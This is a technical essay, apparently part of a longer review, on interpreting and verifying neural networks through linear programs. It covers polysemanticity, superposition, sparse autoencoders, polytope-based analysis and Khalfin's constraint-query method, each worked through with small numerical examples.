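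*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the number of queries much further, to one that grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. But the method works only for networks that add up separate functions of one input each. The paper acknowledges, as Bassan and colleagues do, that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

Another limitation is that the guarantee depends on how much the free pixels may change. In one GTSRB experiment with VeriX, the average explanation had 357 of the 1,024 pixels, and the others could vary by only 0.5%, or about one step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Allowing larger changes usually requires larger explanations.

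These experiments explain a network's output, but VeriX could also explain a neuron's activation, because its definition covers numerical outputs that may change by at most a chosen amount δ. For the pre-activation of a first-layer neuron, freeing pixel i changes the value by at most |w_i|·ε, so we can sort the pixels by |w_i| and free them from smallest to largest until the total change could exceed δ. For deeper neurons, we would again need a long series of verifier calls.

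### Whether linear programs are easy to understand

Busch, Zečević and colleagues (2025) argue in *Elucidating Linear Programs by Neural Encodings* that linear programs are not as simple to explain as commonly assumed, because the relationship between a program's inputs and its solution is hard to understand even though all the equations are visible. They therefore represent the program as a neural network and apply explanation methods designed for networks. They tried this on programs with up to 10,000 dimensions. Khalfin does the reverse, turning a network into a linear program to explain it.

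The objection applies strongly to Khalfin's demonstration. Its program would fit on a few pages, but someone reading the 186 weights as equations would not think of a frame or a belt. That interpretation came from viewing the neurons' patterns as images.

OpenBox's formulas are easier to read for a similar reason. Each of the 784 coefficients corresponds to a pixel, so a person can view them as an image. The 768 coordinates that GPT-2 small uses for each token have no such layout, so an equally exact formula in those coordinates would be much harder to interpret.

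Formal explanations avoid much of the problem because the user sees a set of pixels and doesn't have to read the constraints. The set doesn't show how the pixels combine, but it can be useful even if nobody interprets it. On one MNIST network, VeriX+ explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones, so an unusually large explanation is a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

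Busch and colleagues' objection is therefore most convincing when someone offers the linear program itself as the explanation. For VGG-16, a person would have to read about 15 billion matrix entries, whereas a single query about one of its neurons returns one number.

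## Polysemantic neurons and the limits of neuron-level explanation

Naming a neuron "frame" or "belt" assumes it responds to one thing. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated features (properties of the input that the network represents). For example, a neuron in an image classifier might respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A linear program can bound this neuron's activation correctly, but the bound doesn't show whether the neuron was responding to a cat or a car.

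### How polysemanticity differs from superposition

One possible cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer of m neurons has m dimensions, and a feature's direction lists how much each neuron's value changes when the feature's strength rises by 1. At most m directions can be perpendicular to each other, so with more than m features, some directions overlap and some neurons respond to several features.

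Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as in the two-neuron network. If we treat its inputs x1 and x2 as the features, raising x1 by 1 changes the pre-activations x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 by (1, 1), and raising x2 by 1 changes them by (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are perpendicular. We can recover x1 as half the sum of the pre-activations and x2 as half their difference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect as a 45° rotation, which mixes the features across the neurons without losing information. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) also notes that neurons can be polysemantic when there are no more features than neurons.

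Training can produce polysemantic neurons by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others in which random starting weights assigned several features to one neuron. Regularisation or noise then kept them together, even though the layer had enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

A neuron may also represent a single concept that the researcher doesn't recognise. If a neuron responded to ice, wet leaves and banana skins, it would look polysemantic to someone who hadn't thought of slipperiness. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each cause.

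### Three features in two dimensions

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use colours to illustrate superposition. They represent red, green and blue with only two numbers, using the directions

w1 = (1, 0), w2 = (−1/2, √3/2), w3 = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Each direction has length 1 and is 120° from the other two. The overlap between any two of them, w_i·w_j, is −1/2. If the three colours have strengths f1, f2 and f3 between 0 and 1, the layer's two values are

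h1 = f1 − (f2 + f3)/2 and h2 = 0.866·(f2 − f3).

The first neuron responds to all three colours and the second to two of them. We can estimate the strength of colour i by computing the reading w_i·h and applying ReLU to remove negative values.

| Colours present | h | Readings for red, green, blue | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
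| Red, and green at half strength | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The method is exact when only one colour is present. When red and green are both present at full strength, the reading for blue is −1 instead of 0. ReLU removes this false signal, but red and green still read at half their true strength. If green is at half strength while red is at full strength, the reading for green is 0, so green goes undetected.

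No method can distinguish all three colours at full strength from no colours, because both give h = (0, 0). But if at most two colours are present, h determines their strengths. Combinations that produce the same h differ only by an equal amount added to all three strengths, so only one of them has a smallest strength of zero.

A linear program can find that combination by minimising f1 + f2 + f3 subject to

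f1·w1 + f2·w2 + f3·w3 = h and f1, f2, f3 ≥ 0.

For red and green together, the possible solutions are (1 + t, 1 + t, t) with t ≥ 0. The sum is smallest at t = 0, which gives the correct strengths (1, 1, 0). The ReLU method did not give the correct strengths for this input.

This is an example of basis pursuit. With suitable directions, it can recover any k active features out of n from a number of neurons proportional to k·log(n/k). Shi and colleagues compare this with a single fixed linear readout, for which the number of neurons must grow almost with the square of k. Linear programming is therefore well suited to separating overlapping features, but only if we already know their directions, which we usually don't in a trained network.

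How many features can be recovered also depends on whether the guarantee has to cover every combination. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the ReLU method with a suitable negative bias. Ignoring constant factors, with well-spread directions in m neurons, it can identify which features are present in almost all random combinations of up to about m/log n features, but the limit falls to about √m if the guarantee has to cover every combination. The smaller limit matters more for verification, because a verifier has to cover every input in its set, however rare.

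### Why networks might use superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made the idea well known. The researchers trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. The reconstruction is ReLU(WᵀWf + b), where f lists the feature strengths, the columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a bias. The researchers varied how often each feature was present and how much its reconstruction error counted in the training loss.

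In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for representing five features. It dropped the less important features when all five were usually present, but it could represent all five as a pentagon when each was rare. Neighbouring feature directions in a pentagon have a positive overlap of about 0.31, which ReLU alone cannot remove. A bias of −0.31 removes it but also lowers a true signal from 1 to 0.69.

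Shi and colleagues use an example with two features and one dimension to explain the advantage of sharing a dimension. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. If the network stores only the first feature and always reads the second as 0, its average squared error is p. If it stores h = f1 − f2 instead, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover both features unless they occur together, and the average squared error is 2p². At p = 0.05, sharing lowers the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

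*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis and colleagues, 2022) treats this as competition for limited space. In its model, the most important features each get a whole dimension, the least important get none, and those in between can share dimensions. If a feature's direction has length 1, its share is 1 divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with every feature's direction, including its own. Each colour in the earlier example gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or two thirds of a dimension.

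Superposition can also make a network easier to attack. Elhage and colleagues limited attacks to a tenth of the average input size and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition developed. Features that rarely occur together cause little interference on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can activate many of them at once. A robustness verifier has to cover these combinations too.

These experiments show that training can produce superposition and why it might be useful. But the researchers chose the features, so the results don't show how much of the polysemanticity in ordinary networks comes from superposition.

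### Evidence from an image classifier

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to measure polysemanticity in the channels of ResNet-50, a network trained on photographs. A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. For each channel, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most and turned them into vectors with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They then sorted the vectors into two to five clusters.

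The index multiplies three scores, each adjusted by comparison with randomised data: how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match the image labels, and how clearly CLIP can name each one. In one channel with a high index, about 54% of the patches showed column-like structures and 46% showed foliage. Later layers had higher scores than earlier ones.

The index distinguished real channels in the last group of layers from randomised ones with an AUROC of 0.987, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (One passage in the paper gives 0.599, apparently by mistake.) But the randomised data for the cluster separation score came from rotating the vectors, which preserves the distances between them. The clusters should therefore survive, so it is unclear why this score separated real from randomised channels perfectly. The label and naming scores don't have this problem, and reached AUROCs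 of 0.934 and 0.874 on their own.

Gupta and Kumar also edited images for ten channels. Replacing the most activating patch with another from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's typical range. A patch from the channel's other cluster lowered it, which is surprising if the channel responds strongly to both. The rankings were also unstable, since using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated only about 0.42 with the original. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that some channels respond to distinct groups of images, but weak evidence about which ones do.

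Another problem is that the strongest activations account for little of a neuron's effect. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off ResNet-50's channels one at a time and measured how the classifications changed. The 0.2% of images that activated a channel most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect on average, and the top 10% for 31%. One channel responded to snow and skiing at high activations but to dogs and similar animals at lower ones, so an explanation based only on its strongest activations would have missed the animals.

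### Feature channel coding

Polysemantic neurons can be part of an orderly code. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) studied networks that compute Boolean expressions, which combine true and false values with "and" and "or". They propose that the network computes each feature through a particular set of neurons, called a channel. Different channels share neurons, so a single neuron can serve several features. In one network with 16 neurons and eight clauses, one neuron served four features.

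A smaller example shows how such a code can work. Suppose five neurons, A to E, have to compute "p and q" and "r and s", where each input is 0 or 1:

A = B = ReLU(p + q − 1), C = ReLU(p + q + r + s − 1), D = E = ReLU(r + s − 1).

The channel for "p and q" is A, B and C, and the channel for "r and s" is C, D and E.

| Inputs equal to 1 | A | B | C | A + B + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
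| r, s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| p, r | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| p, r, s | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Neuron C is 1 in the first three rows, although "p and q" is true only in the first and neither expression is true in the third. But A + B + C is at least 3 whenever "p and q" is true and at most 2 otherwise, so the whole channel correctly computes "p and q". Neuron C is polysemantic even though the layer has more neurons than features.

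Adler and colleagues found codes in their networks from the signs of the weights and biases, without training a second network to look for features. This works well for Boolean expressions, where the researchers know what the network should compute. Their tests used only 16, 32 and 64 neurons, so it is unclear whether the same analysis would work on a language model.

### What a correct bound leaves undetermined

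The problem for neuron-level explanation can be set out as an argument:

1. A neuron-level explanation gives each neuron one meaning.
2. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features.
3. A bound on such a neuron's activation does not show which feature caused it.

If all three are true, a linear program can give a correct bound and still leave the explanation undetermined.

The argument from polysemantic neurons applies to explanations that give each neuron one meaning, as the pattern names in *Demo 2* do. It does not apply to VeriX, which only identifies inputs that guarantee a prediction, or to OpenBox, which gives the formula of a linear region.

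There is good evidence that many neurons respond to several features under the usual definition of a feature, but the claim depends on that definition. The banana-skin neuron would no longer be polysemantic if we counted slipperiness as one feature, and a broad enough definition could make almost any neuron appear to have one meaning.

A bound on a neuron's activation may not identify the cause unless the program includes other constraints. Suppose we know only that neuron C is at least 1. The cause could be p and q, r and s, or one input from each pair. If we also require r = s = 0, C can reach 1 only when p = q = 1. We can add this constraint because the features here are inputs, but nobody knows how to write such constraints for features like cat faces and car fronts.

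We could also change the objective from C to A + B + C. If p and q are both 1, the minimum of this sum is 3. If p + q is at most 1, its maximum is 2, even when the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. A linear program can prove both bounds, and together they identify what the channel computes. So the ambiguity comes partly from using a single neuron as the objective, and a different objective can remove it if we know which neurons to combine.

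Neuron C still never exceeds 3 when the inputs lie between 0 and 1, whatever label we give it. Robustness proofs use bounds like this without assigning meanings to neurons, so polysemanticity does not invalidate those proofs.

### Narrowing the input set

One reply is to restrict the inputs until only one of the neuron's features can vary. In a small box around a photograph of a ski slope, for example, the channel that responds to snow and dogs may respond only to snow. We could also require its activation to be high, which is a linear inequality. This would make the explanation more precise, but it would leave out the lower activations, where the channel responds to dogs and where much of a typical channel's effect comes from.

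Another restriction rules out combinations of features that rarely occur together. In the colour example, the first neuron ranges from −1 to 1 if any combination is allowed. If we require f1 + f2 + f3 ≤ 1, its minimum rises to −0.5. This single inequality tightens the bound, but again we need to know the features. A proof for this smaller set also doesn't cover an attacker who activates green and blue together.

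### Describing a neuron as a mix of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng instead drop the assumption that each neuron has one meaning. They describe a neuron's activation as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2·(snow) + 0.5·(dog). Each concept's score is how likely it is to be in the image, which a model called SigLIP can estimate. The method finds weights that predict the activation across its whole range and keeps at most ten concepts per neuron. It takes about four seconds per neuron, plus the time to score the images once.

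To test each description, a second SigLIP model used it to predict the neuron's activation on new images. For ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, twice the 0.19 of the best earlier method. However, at that correlation, a description accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation.

A second test replaced the neuron's activation with the prediction and measured how much the network's output changed. A score of 1 would mean no change, and using the neuron's average activation on every image would score 0. The new method scored 0.07, compared with 0.02 for the best earlier one. Low scores could reflect poor descriptions or a poor simulator, but Oikarinen and Weng think they are in large part due to the neurons having no simple explanation.

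So a mix of concepts is more accurate than a single name but still misses most of what the neurons do. Such a description would also be hard to verify for every image in a box, because the linear program would have to include SigLIP, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, as well as ResNet-50.

### What a sparse autoencoder adds to the linear program

A more ambitious reply is to stop explaining neurons and look for the features themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite a layer's activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its basic form computes

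f = ReLU(E·h + b) and ĥ = D·f + c.

The entries of f are called latents, and each column of D is a dictionary direction. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the biases b and c so that ĥ is close to h and most latents are zero. Researchers then try to give each latent one meaning.

Since this encoder uses only linear functions and ReLU, we can add it to the linear program. A dictionary with M entries adds M pre-activations and M latents as variables, along with M equations and up to 3M triangle inequalities. Including the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ for a layer of m values adds another m variables and m equations.

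The table gives the additional size for two examples. The first adds a 12-entry dictionary to the first hidden layer of the 49-3-3-10 network. The second takes the 768 values that GPT-2 small uses for one token in one layer and adds a dictionary with 32 times as many entries.

| Addition | 3 neurons, 12 entries | 768 values, 24,576 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 27 | 49,920 |
| Equations | 15 | 25,344 |
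| Triangle inequalities, at most | 36 | 73,728 |
| Weights | 72 | 37.7 million |

The small network's program had 28 constraints, not counting the limits on the inputs, and adding the dictionary could raise this to 79. In GPT-2 small, one dictionary of this size has eight times as many latents as its block has GELU neurons, and the program needs a copy of the dictionary for every token that can vary.

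The number of constraints still grows linearly with dictionary size, but an exact answer may take much more computation because a verifier may have to split each unstable latent into cases. Sparsity helps if most latents stay off throughout the input set. On a larger set, different inputs may activate different latents, so many could be unstable.

We don't need the reconstruction error if we only want to bound a latent, because the original network still computes the output. We do need it if we replace h with ĥ and want the result to apply to the original network. For a score v·h, the exact relationship is

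v·h = v·ĥ + v·e,

so a bound on v·ĥ alone is not enough.

The colour example shows why a small average error doesn't solve this. If its three directions are the dictionary and its ReLU readings are the latents, red alone is reconstructed exactly, but for red and green together ĥ is half of h, and the error has length 0.5. If each colour is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 3 inputs in 10,000. These cases would have little effect on training, but a sound verifier has to allow for an error of 0.5 if the input set includes them.

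Basis pursuit would reconstruct h exactly here. But copying its constraints into the verifier's program is not enough, because they allow every combination of strengths that produces h, including those with a larger sum. The verifier would also need conditions that force the sum to be as small as possible.

A dictionary could still allow new queries. To test whether a latent f_i with dictionary direction d_i matters, we could subtract its contribution f_i·d_i from h and pass the result through a second copy of the later layers. A linear program could then bound the change in the output over a whole set of inputs, which would show how much the later layers depend on that direction. However, the second copy would double the later layers' part of the program, and the relaxation gaps of both copies would add up.

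### Evidence for and against sparse autoencoders

Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite work that used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable concepts in the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Shi and colleagues conclude that features found by such methods can be useful in particular settings for detecting concepts and changing a model's behaviour.

Work by Liu and others in 2026 gives some further support. Two networks can represent the same features in different directions, so comparing their raw activations understates how similar they are. In pretrained vision and language models, the dictionary latents matched more closely between networks than the raw activations did. This suggests the dictionaries capture some shared structure, though not that each latent corresponds to one feature.

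The strongest evidence against sparse autoencoders concerns how researchers evaluate their latents. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. Shi and colleagues report that these scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that training has found the network's own features. A good bound on a latent's activation would not show this either, since a linear program can bound the activation along any direction, including a random one.

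Even a well-trained dictionary's latents may not match the network's features one to one. One feature can split into several latents, and dictionaries trained from different random seeds can learn different latents. If a feature is split, a proof that one latent stays at zero would not show that the feature is absent, because another latent might represent it.

Two studies from 2025 also reached different conclusions about how robustness affects the number of features. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust image classifiers with less error, and took this as a sign of less superposition. Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread across the latents, and found that this number could rise as robustness improved. Both findings could be correct because the studies used different measures, but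 neither measure yet reliably counts the features a network represents.

Some features may not have a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions. A dictionary can approximate a curve with many short pieces, but each piece would be a separate latent with only part of the meaning. Some researchers propose using linear regions as the unit of explanation instead of individual neurons or directions.

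## Regions and whole polytopes as the unit of analysis

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) propose explaining a network through groups of neighbouring linear regions. When they scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar in InceptionV1, an image classifier, the network classified the image as a cheetah. This is a problem for explanations based on directions, because if a direction represents a feature, scaling up the activations should strengthen that feature without turning it into a different one.

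Scaling can have this effect because it can switch later neurons on or off. In the two-neuron network with the extra neuron z3 = ReLU(z1 + z2 − 1), the input (0.4, 0.1) gives z1 + z2 = 0.8, so z3 is off. Doubling the input raises the sum to 1.6 and turns z3 on, so the two inputs lie in different linear regions even though they have the same direction.

### Grouping activations by pattern

Black and colleagues define regions in the activation space of a hidden layer instead of the input space. They treat the layer's values as the input to the rest of the network and use a list of ones and zeros to record which later neurons are on. This list, which they call a spline code, is the activation pattern of that part of the network.

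Two neighbouring regions usually differ in a single neuron, so their affine functions are similar unless that neuron has unusually large weights. The Hamming distance between two codes, which is the number of neurons on which they disagree, therefore roughly measures how differently the network treats two activations. Black and colleagues suggest that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar functions. Directions still matter in this account because the function is affine within each region.

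### Do the groups have one meaning?

If the proposal is right, a polysemantic direction should pass through several groups of regions, and each group should have one meaning. Black and colleagues looked for such groups by clustering activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small, and then by clustering the codes alone.

Most clusters of activations seemed to have one meaning. Some in InceptionV1 contained particular kinds of animals, and some in GPT-2 small contained DNA strings or emotional states. The clusters of codes were also easy to interpret. Some from the last few layers of GPT-2 small contained decimal points, spans of time, or references to figures and tables. This is a little surprising because a code leaves out the sizes of the activations, although it still shows which polytope each one is in.

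The evidence that regions are better than directions is weaker. Black and colleagues don't state what share of the clusters had one meaning. They also extracted 64 directions from the fourth layer of GPT-2 small with a standard factorisation method, and found that these mostly had one meaning too. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter pointed out that we should expect similar inputs to have similar activations. A stronger test would be to take one polysemantic direction and check whether its different meanings fall into different groups of regions.

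### Boundaries between classes

Black and colleagues also predicted that more region boundaries would separate images of different classes than images of the same class. They measured the density of boundaries by dividing the Hamming distance between two codes by the ordinary distance between the activations. In the two-neuron network, both neurons are on at (0.5, 0.1) and both are off at (−0.5, 0.1). The points are 1 apart, so the density is 2. Between (0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.9), only z2 switches and the points are 0.8 apart, so the density is 1.25.

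In InceptionV1, the average density was lower within classes than between them, and the difference grew towards the output. An untrained network did not show this pattern. The difference was statistically significant (p ≈ 4 × 10^−46), but Black and colleagues describe it as small. The measure can miss boundaries, because a neuron that switches on and then off again between the two points has the same state at both.

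Their third prediction was that scaling an activation would change the predicted class where it crossed many boundaries, but this held only partly. Boundary density peaked about halfway between the original activation and zero, even for random noise directions, but not in an untrained network. When the researchers scaled activations up, the class often changed where there were few boundaries. They suggest that large activations can move a long way even if the function changes little. Dense boundaries may therefore not explain why the cougar became a cheetah.

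### Layer normalisation and random networks

Another commenter raised a problem with applying the idea to transformers, which normalise each token's vector before every block processes it. The scaling factor depends on all the features present, so the network cannot easily control it. If meaning depended on the region, rescaling could move an activation into a region with a different meaning, so training should favour encoding meaning in directions.

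Sharkey, one of the paper's two lead authors, replied that this seemed reasonable, but a network could have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If every boundary passes through the origin, scaling a point never moves it across one, so each region is a set of directions. This is true of the original two-neuron network because it has no biases. Adding z3 introduces a bias of −1 and a boundary that misses the origin. Sharkey also said that he and his colleagues had not thought much about layer normalisation.

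The objection is correct for a single block, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Normalisation maps an activation and its double to the same vector, so the block gives both the same output. But a transformer adds that output to the original, unnormalised vector. If a block adds (0, 1) to (1, 0), it also adds (0, 1) to (2, 0), giving (1, 1) and (2, 1). These results point in different directions, so the next block may treat them differently. Scaling can therefore change the meaning of a direction over several blocks.

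*Re-Examining LayerNorm*, from Conjecture, the company where Black and colleagues did their research, describes both direction-based and polytope-based theories as unhelpful, or even harmful, for understanding what normalisation does to a network's representations.

Every ReLU network has linear regions, including one with random weights, so their existence is not evidence that they are meaningful. The comparisons with an untrained network partly address this objection, because the differences in density appeared only after training. The comparisons do not cover the clusters, which might appear without training if similar inputs already produce similar codes.

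### Later tests on language models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for regions where a language model's output stays nearly constant. They took the vectors that two prompts produced after the model's first layer, moved from one to the other in small steps, and ran the remaining layers at each step. In one test on Qwen2-0.5B, both prompts began a sentence about a house, one ending in "very" and the other in "in". The output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the areas on either side of such a jump stable regions.

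Janiak and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts. The jumps were sharper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and became sharper during training. In untrained models the output changed at a nearly steady rate, so the objection about random networks does not apply to stable regions. But they also saw a steady change between similar prompts in a trained model, and took this to mean that both prompts were in the same stable region. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the curve alone whether two prompts share a stable region or there are no stable regions.

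Stable regions seem to be much larger than linear regions. Along a path between two unrelated prompts, the output usually jumped once, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign. (A gate controls how much of a signal passes, and its sign plays a role similar to a ReLU neuron's on/off state.) But Janiak and colleagues compared the gates only at the start and end of the path, so the signs could all have changed at the jump. Only sign changes inside a stable region would show that it contains many linear regions. They describe this evidence as indirect and note that Gemma models did not show the same effect.

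Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, give up polytopes altogether. They describe the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as a collection of Gaussian clouds. If an activation x belongs clearly to cloud k, it is approximately

x ≈ μ_k + W_k·z,

where μ_k is the cloud's centre, the columns of W_k are ten directions of variation, and z gives the position along them. An activation between clouds is a weighted mix of such terms.

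The study fitted 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clouds to 100 million activations. Some clouds were narrow, such as one for the word "in", while others covered broad topics such as films. A concept like emotion often spanned several neighbouring clouds. In most settings, moving an activation towards a cloud's centre steered the model's text more effectively than using a sparse autoencoder's features.

These results are better evidence than the earlier clusters that regions are useful, because the researchers intervened on the model and measured the effect. But they don't support using activation patterns in particular to define regions, since the method ignores which neurons are on. The boundary between two clouds is also usually curved, so a linear program can only approximate it.

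### Does grouping avoid the growth in regions?

A sample of n inputs falls in at most n linear regions. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) uses this limit by working only with the activation patterns that occur in the data, as OpenBox does. *REALM* (2026) merges patterns into fewer groups and fits a simple model to each. Grouping therefore avoids the exponential growth in the number of regions when the goal is to describe a sample.

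The size of the description depends on how many groups the researcher chooses and doesn't increase with the number of linear regions. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so describing 32,000 groups with one centre and ten directions each takes about 1.4 billion numbers, a large but manageable amount.

Exponential growth can return if features combine freely, because clustering puts each activation in only one group. Clustering cannot describe a photograph of a duck on a sunny day as "duck" plus "sunny" unless another method splits the group into its parts. Covering every combination of 20 independent yes-or-no features would take 2^20 (about a million) groups, but only 20 directions. Black and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for directions among the codes instead of clustering them. They are also unsure whether the benefits of the polytope lens justify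 its extra complexity.

Grouping is less helpful for proofs, because a verifier has to cover patterns that no example has produced. Each code for the last three blocks of GPT-2 small has 9,216 entries. About 5.5 × 10^17 codes differ from a given code in at most five places, although many of them may be impossible.

The union of the regions in a group also may not be convex. In the two-neuron network, a group could contain the triangle where only z1 is on and the triangle where only z2 is on. These are at the top and bottom of the square and touch only at the origin. The smallest convex set that contains both is the whole square, so a single linear program for this group would also include the other two triangles.

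Some groups of regions are easier to handle because a single inequality describes them. For example, the two triangles where z1 is on make up the part of the square where x1 + x2 ≥ 0. This group is a branch in branch and bound. But verifiers choose such groups to tighten a bound, so there is no reason to expect each one to have a single meaning.

### Khalfin's marbles

The method that Khalfin proposes for studying a whole polytope of activations comes from problems with incomplete data, where many different states of the world fit the available facts. He illustrates it with a collection of marbles, of which B are blue, G are green and Y are yellow:

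B + G ≥ 8, B + G + Y = 25, B + Y ≤ 21, B ≤ 10, G ≤ 10.

The method finds how many marbles must belong to each colour, then how many more must belong to a broader group, here "blue or yellow". It finds each minimum by solving a small linear program.

| Group | Smallest total | Reason | Already assigned within the group | Added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 4 | At most 21 are blue or yellow | 0 | 4 |
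| Yellow | 5 | At most 10 are blue and 10 green | 0 | 5 |
| Blue | 0 | 10 green and 15 yellow is possible | 0 | 0 |
| Blue or yellow | 15 | At most 10 are green | 5 | 10 |
| All marbles | 25 | Given | 19 | 6 |

We know ten further marbles are blue or yellow, but not how many of each. The last six could be any of the three colours, within the limits. The figure for blue also requires B ≥ 0, which the slides omit. Without it, the five listed constraints would allow B to be −2.

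Khalfin also suggests estimating the minimums from sample points in the polytope, but unlike the linear program, this can overestimate them. If every sampled collection happened to have at least six green marbles, the estimate would be six, although the constraints guarantee only four.

### Choosing the next constraint

Next, we decide which extra fact would be most useful. Suppose we ask for the number of blue marbles and the answer is 7. Then at least 8 must be yellow, because at most 10 are green. This assigns all 15 marbles in the blue-or-yellow group to a colour but leaves six unassigned. If we instead learn that 7 marbles are green, none are left unassigned, because the other 18 must be blue or yellow. But nine of those 18 could still be either colour.

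Khalfin compares such queries with a score Q, which adds up each group's smallest total, giving more weight to narrower groups. For each set of queries, Q is calculated from the answers that make this sum lowest. With equal weights on the four groups below "all marbles", Q starts at 4 + 5 + 0 + 15 = 24. Asking for the number of green marbles raises it to 30, and asking for blue raises it to 34.

Khalfin describes Q as the remaining uncertainty, but extra constraints can only raise a minimum or leave it unchanged, so Q measures what we know. For a fixed number of queries, he calls the lowest Q the best case and the highest Q the worst case, but under his formula the "worst case" would be the most informative choice of queries.

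His airline example uses this "worst case" setting and covers Southwest Airlines on 15 January 2011, with 69 airports and 2,381 flights. The aim is to work out how many of 209,459 people were east or west of the Mississippi at noon. Each query counts the people at one airport.

| Queries | At least this many east | At least this many west | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | 81,154 | 123,766 | 4,539 |
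| 31 | 82,328 | 126,520 | 611 |
| 32 | 82,528 | 126,931 | 0 |

The original data already determined the location of about 98% of the people. The first 16 queries added nothing, but 32 queries, fewer than half the number of airports, were enough to determine the rest. The confusion about Q makes it unclear whether these figures are for the most useful or the least useful queries.

### From marbles to activations

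Khalfin's slides report no result for a neural network, but the two-neuron network suggests what the method could find. If x1 ranges from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −1 to 1, either neuron can be 0, but their sum is at least 1 because z1 + z2 ≥ 2·x1. We can't assign this guaranteed total of 1 to either neuron, just as we couldn't assign a single color to the marbles that are blue or yellow. If z1 = 0.3, z2 must be at least 0.7, which the neurons' separate ranges would not show.

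The comparison with missing data is imperfect because someone could look up the number of people at an airport, whereas we can compute every activation by running the network on an input. A constraint such as z1 = 0.3 therefore restricts the inputs we are considering rather than filling in missing data, and the result applies only to those inputs.

We can also shrink a polytope without learning anything new about the network. For example, adding z1 + z2 ≤ 2 on the full square only removes impossible points from the relaxation. A method that rewarded any reduction in size could choose constraints that correct the relaxation over those that help explain the network.

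Someone also has to choose the groups. In the marble example, each colour belongs to one branch of a tree, but a polysemantic neuron may belong to several groups. For example, the shared neuron in the five-neuron code for "p and q" and "r and s" would have to be in both channels.

### The cost of the method

Each group needs its own copy of the variables and constraints, because different groups reach their minimums at different points. The collection with 4 green marbles has 21 blue or yellow marbles, but the blue-or-yellow group reaches its minimum of 15 only when 10 marbles are green. If the original program has m constraints and n variables, the combined program for g groups has g·m constraints and g·n variables.

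The program for the 49-3-3-10 digit network, for example, has 71 variables and 28 constraints besides the input limits. One group per hidden neuron, one per hidden layer and one for all six neurons make nine groups. With a copy of the program for each group, there are 639 variables and 252 such constraints in total.

Choosing queries adds a binary variable y_i for each quantity i that we could ask about. If y_i is 1, every copy must use the same value z_i for that quantity, where z_i is the unknown answer. Khalfin writes this as y_i·(x_gi − z_i) = 0, where x_gi is the value in group g's copy. To avoid multiplying variables, we can choose a sufficiently large constant M and replace each equation with

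−M·(1 − y_i) ≤ x_gi − z_i ≤ M·(1 − y_i).

For six possible queries and nine groups, this adds six binary variables, six unknown answers and 108 inequalities. The program is still small, but for VGG-16, one copy per ReLU neuron would produce about 2 × 10^17 matrix entries. Without queries, the copies are independent and a solver can process them one at a time, much as verifiers do for intermediate bounds. Queries link the copies through the shared answers, so this no longer works directly.

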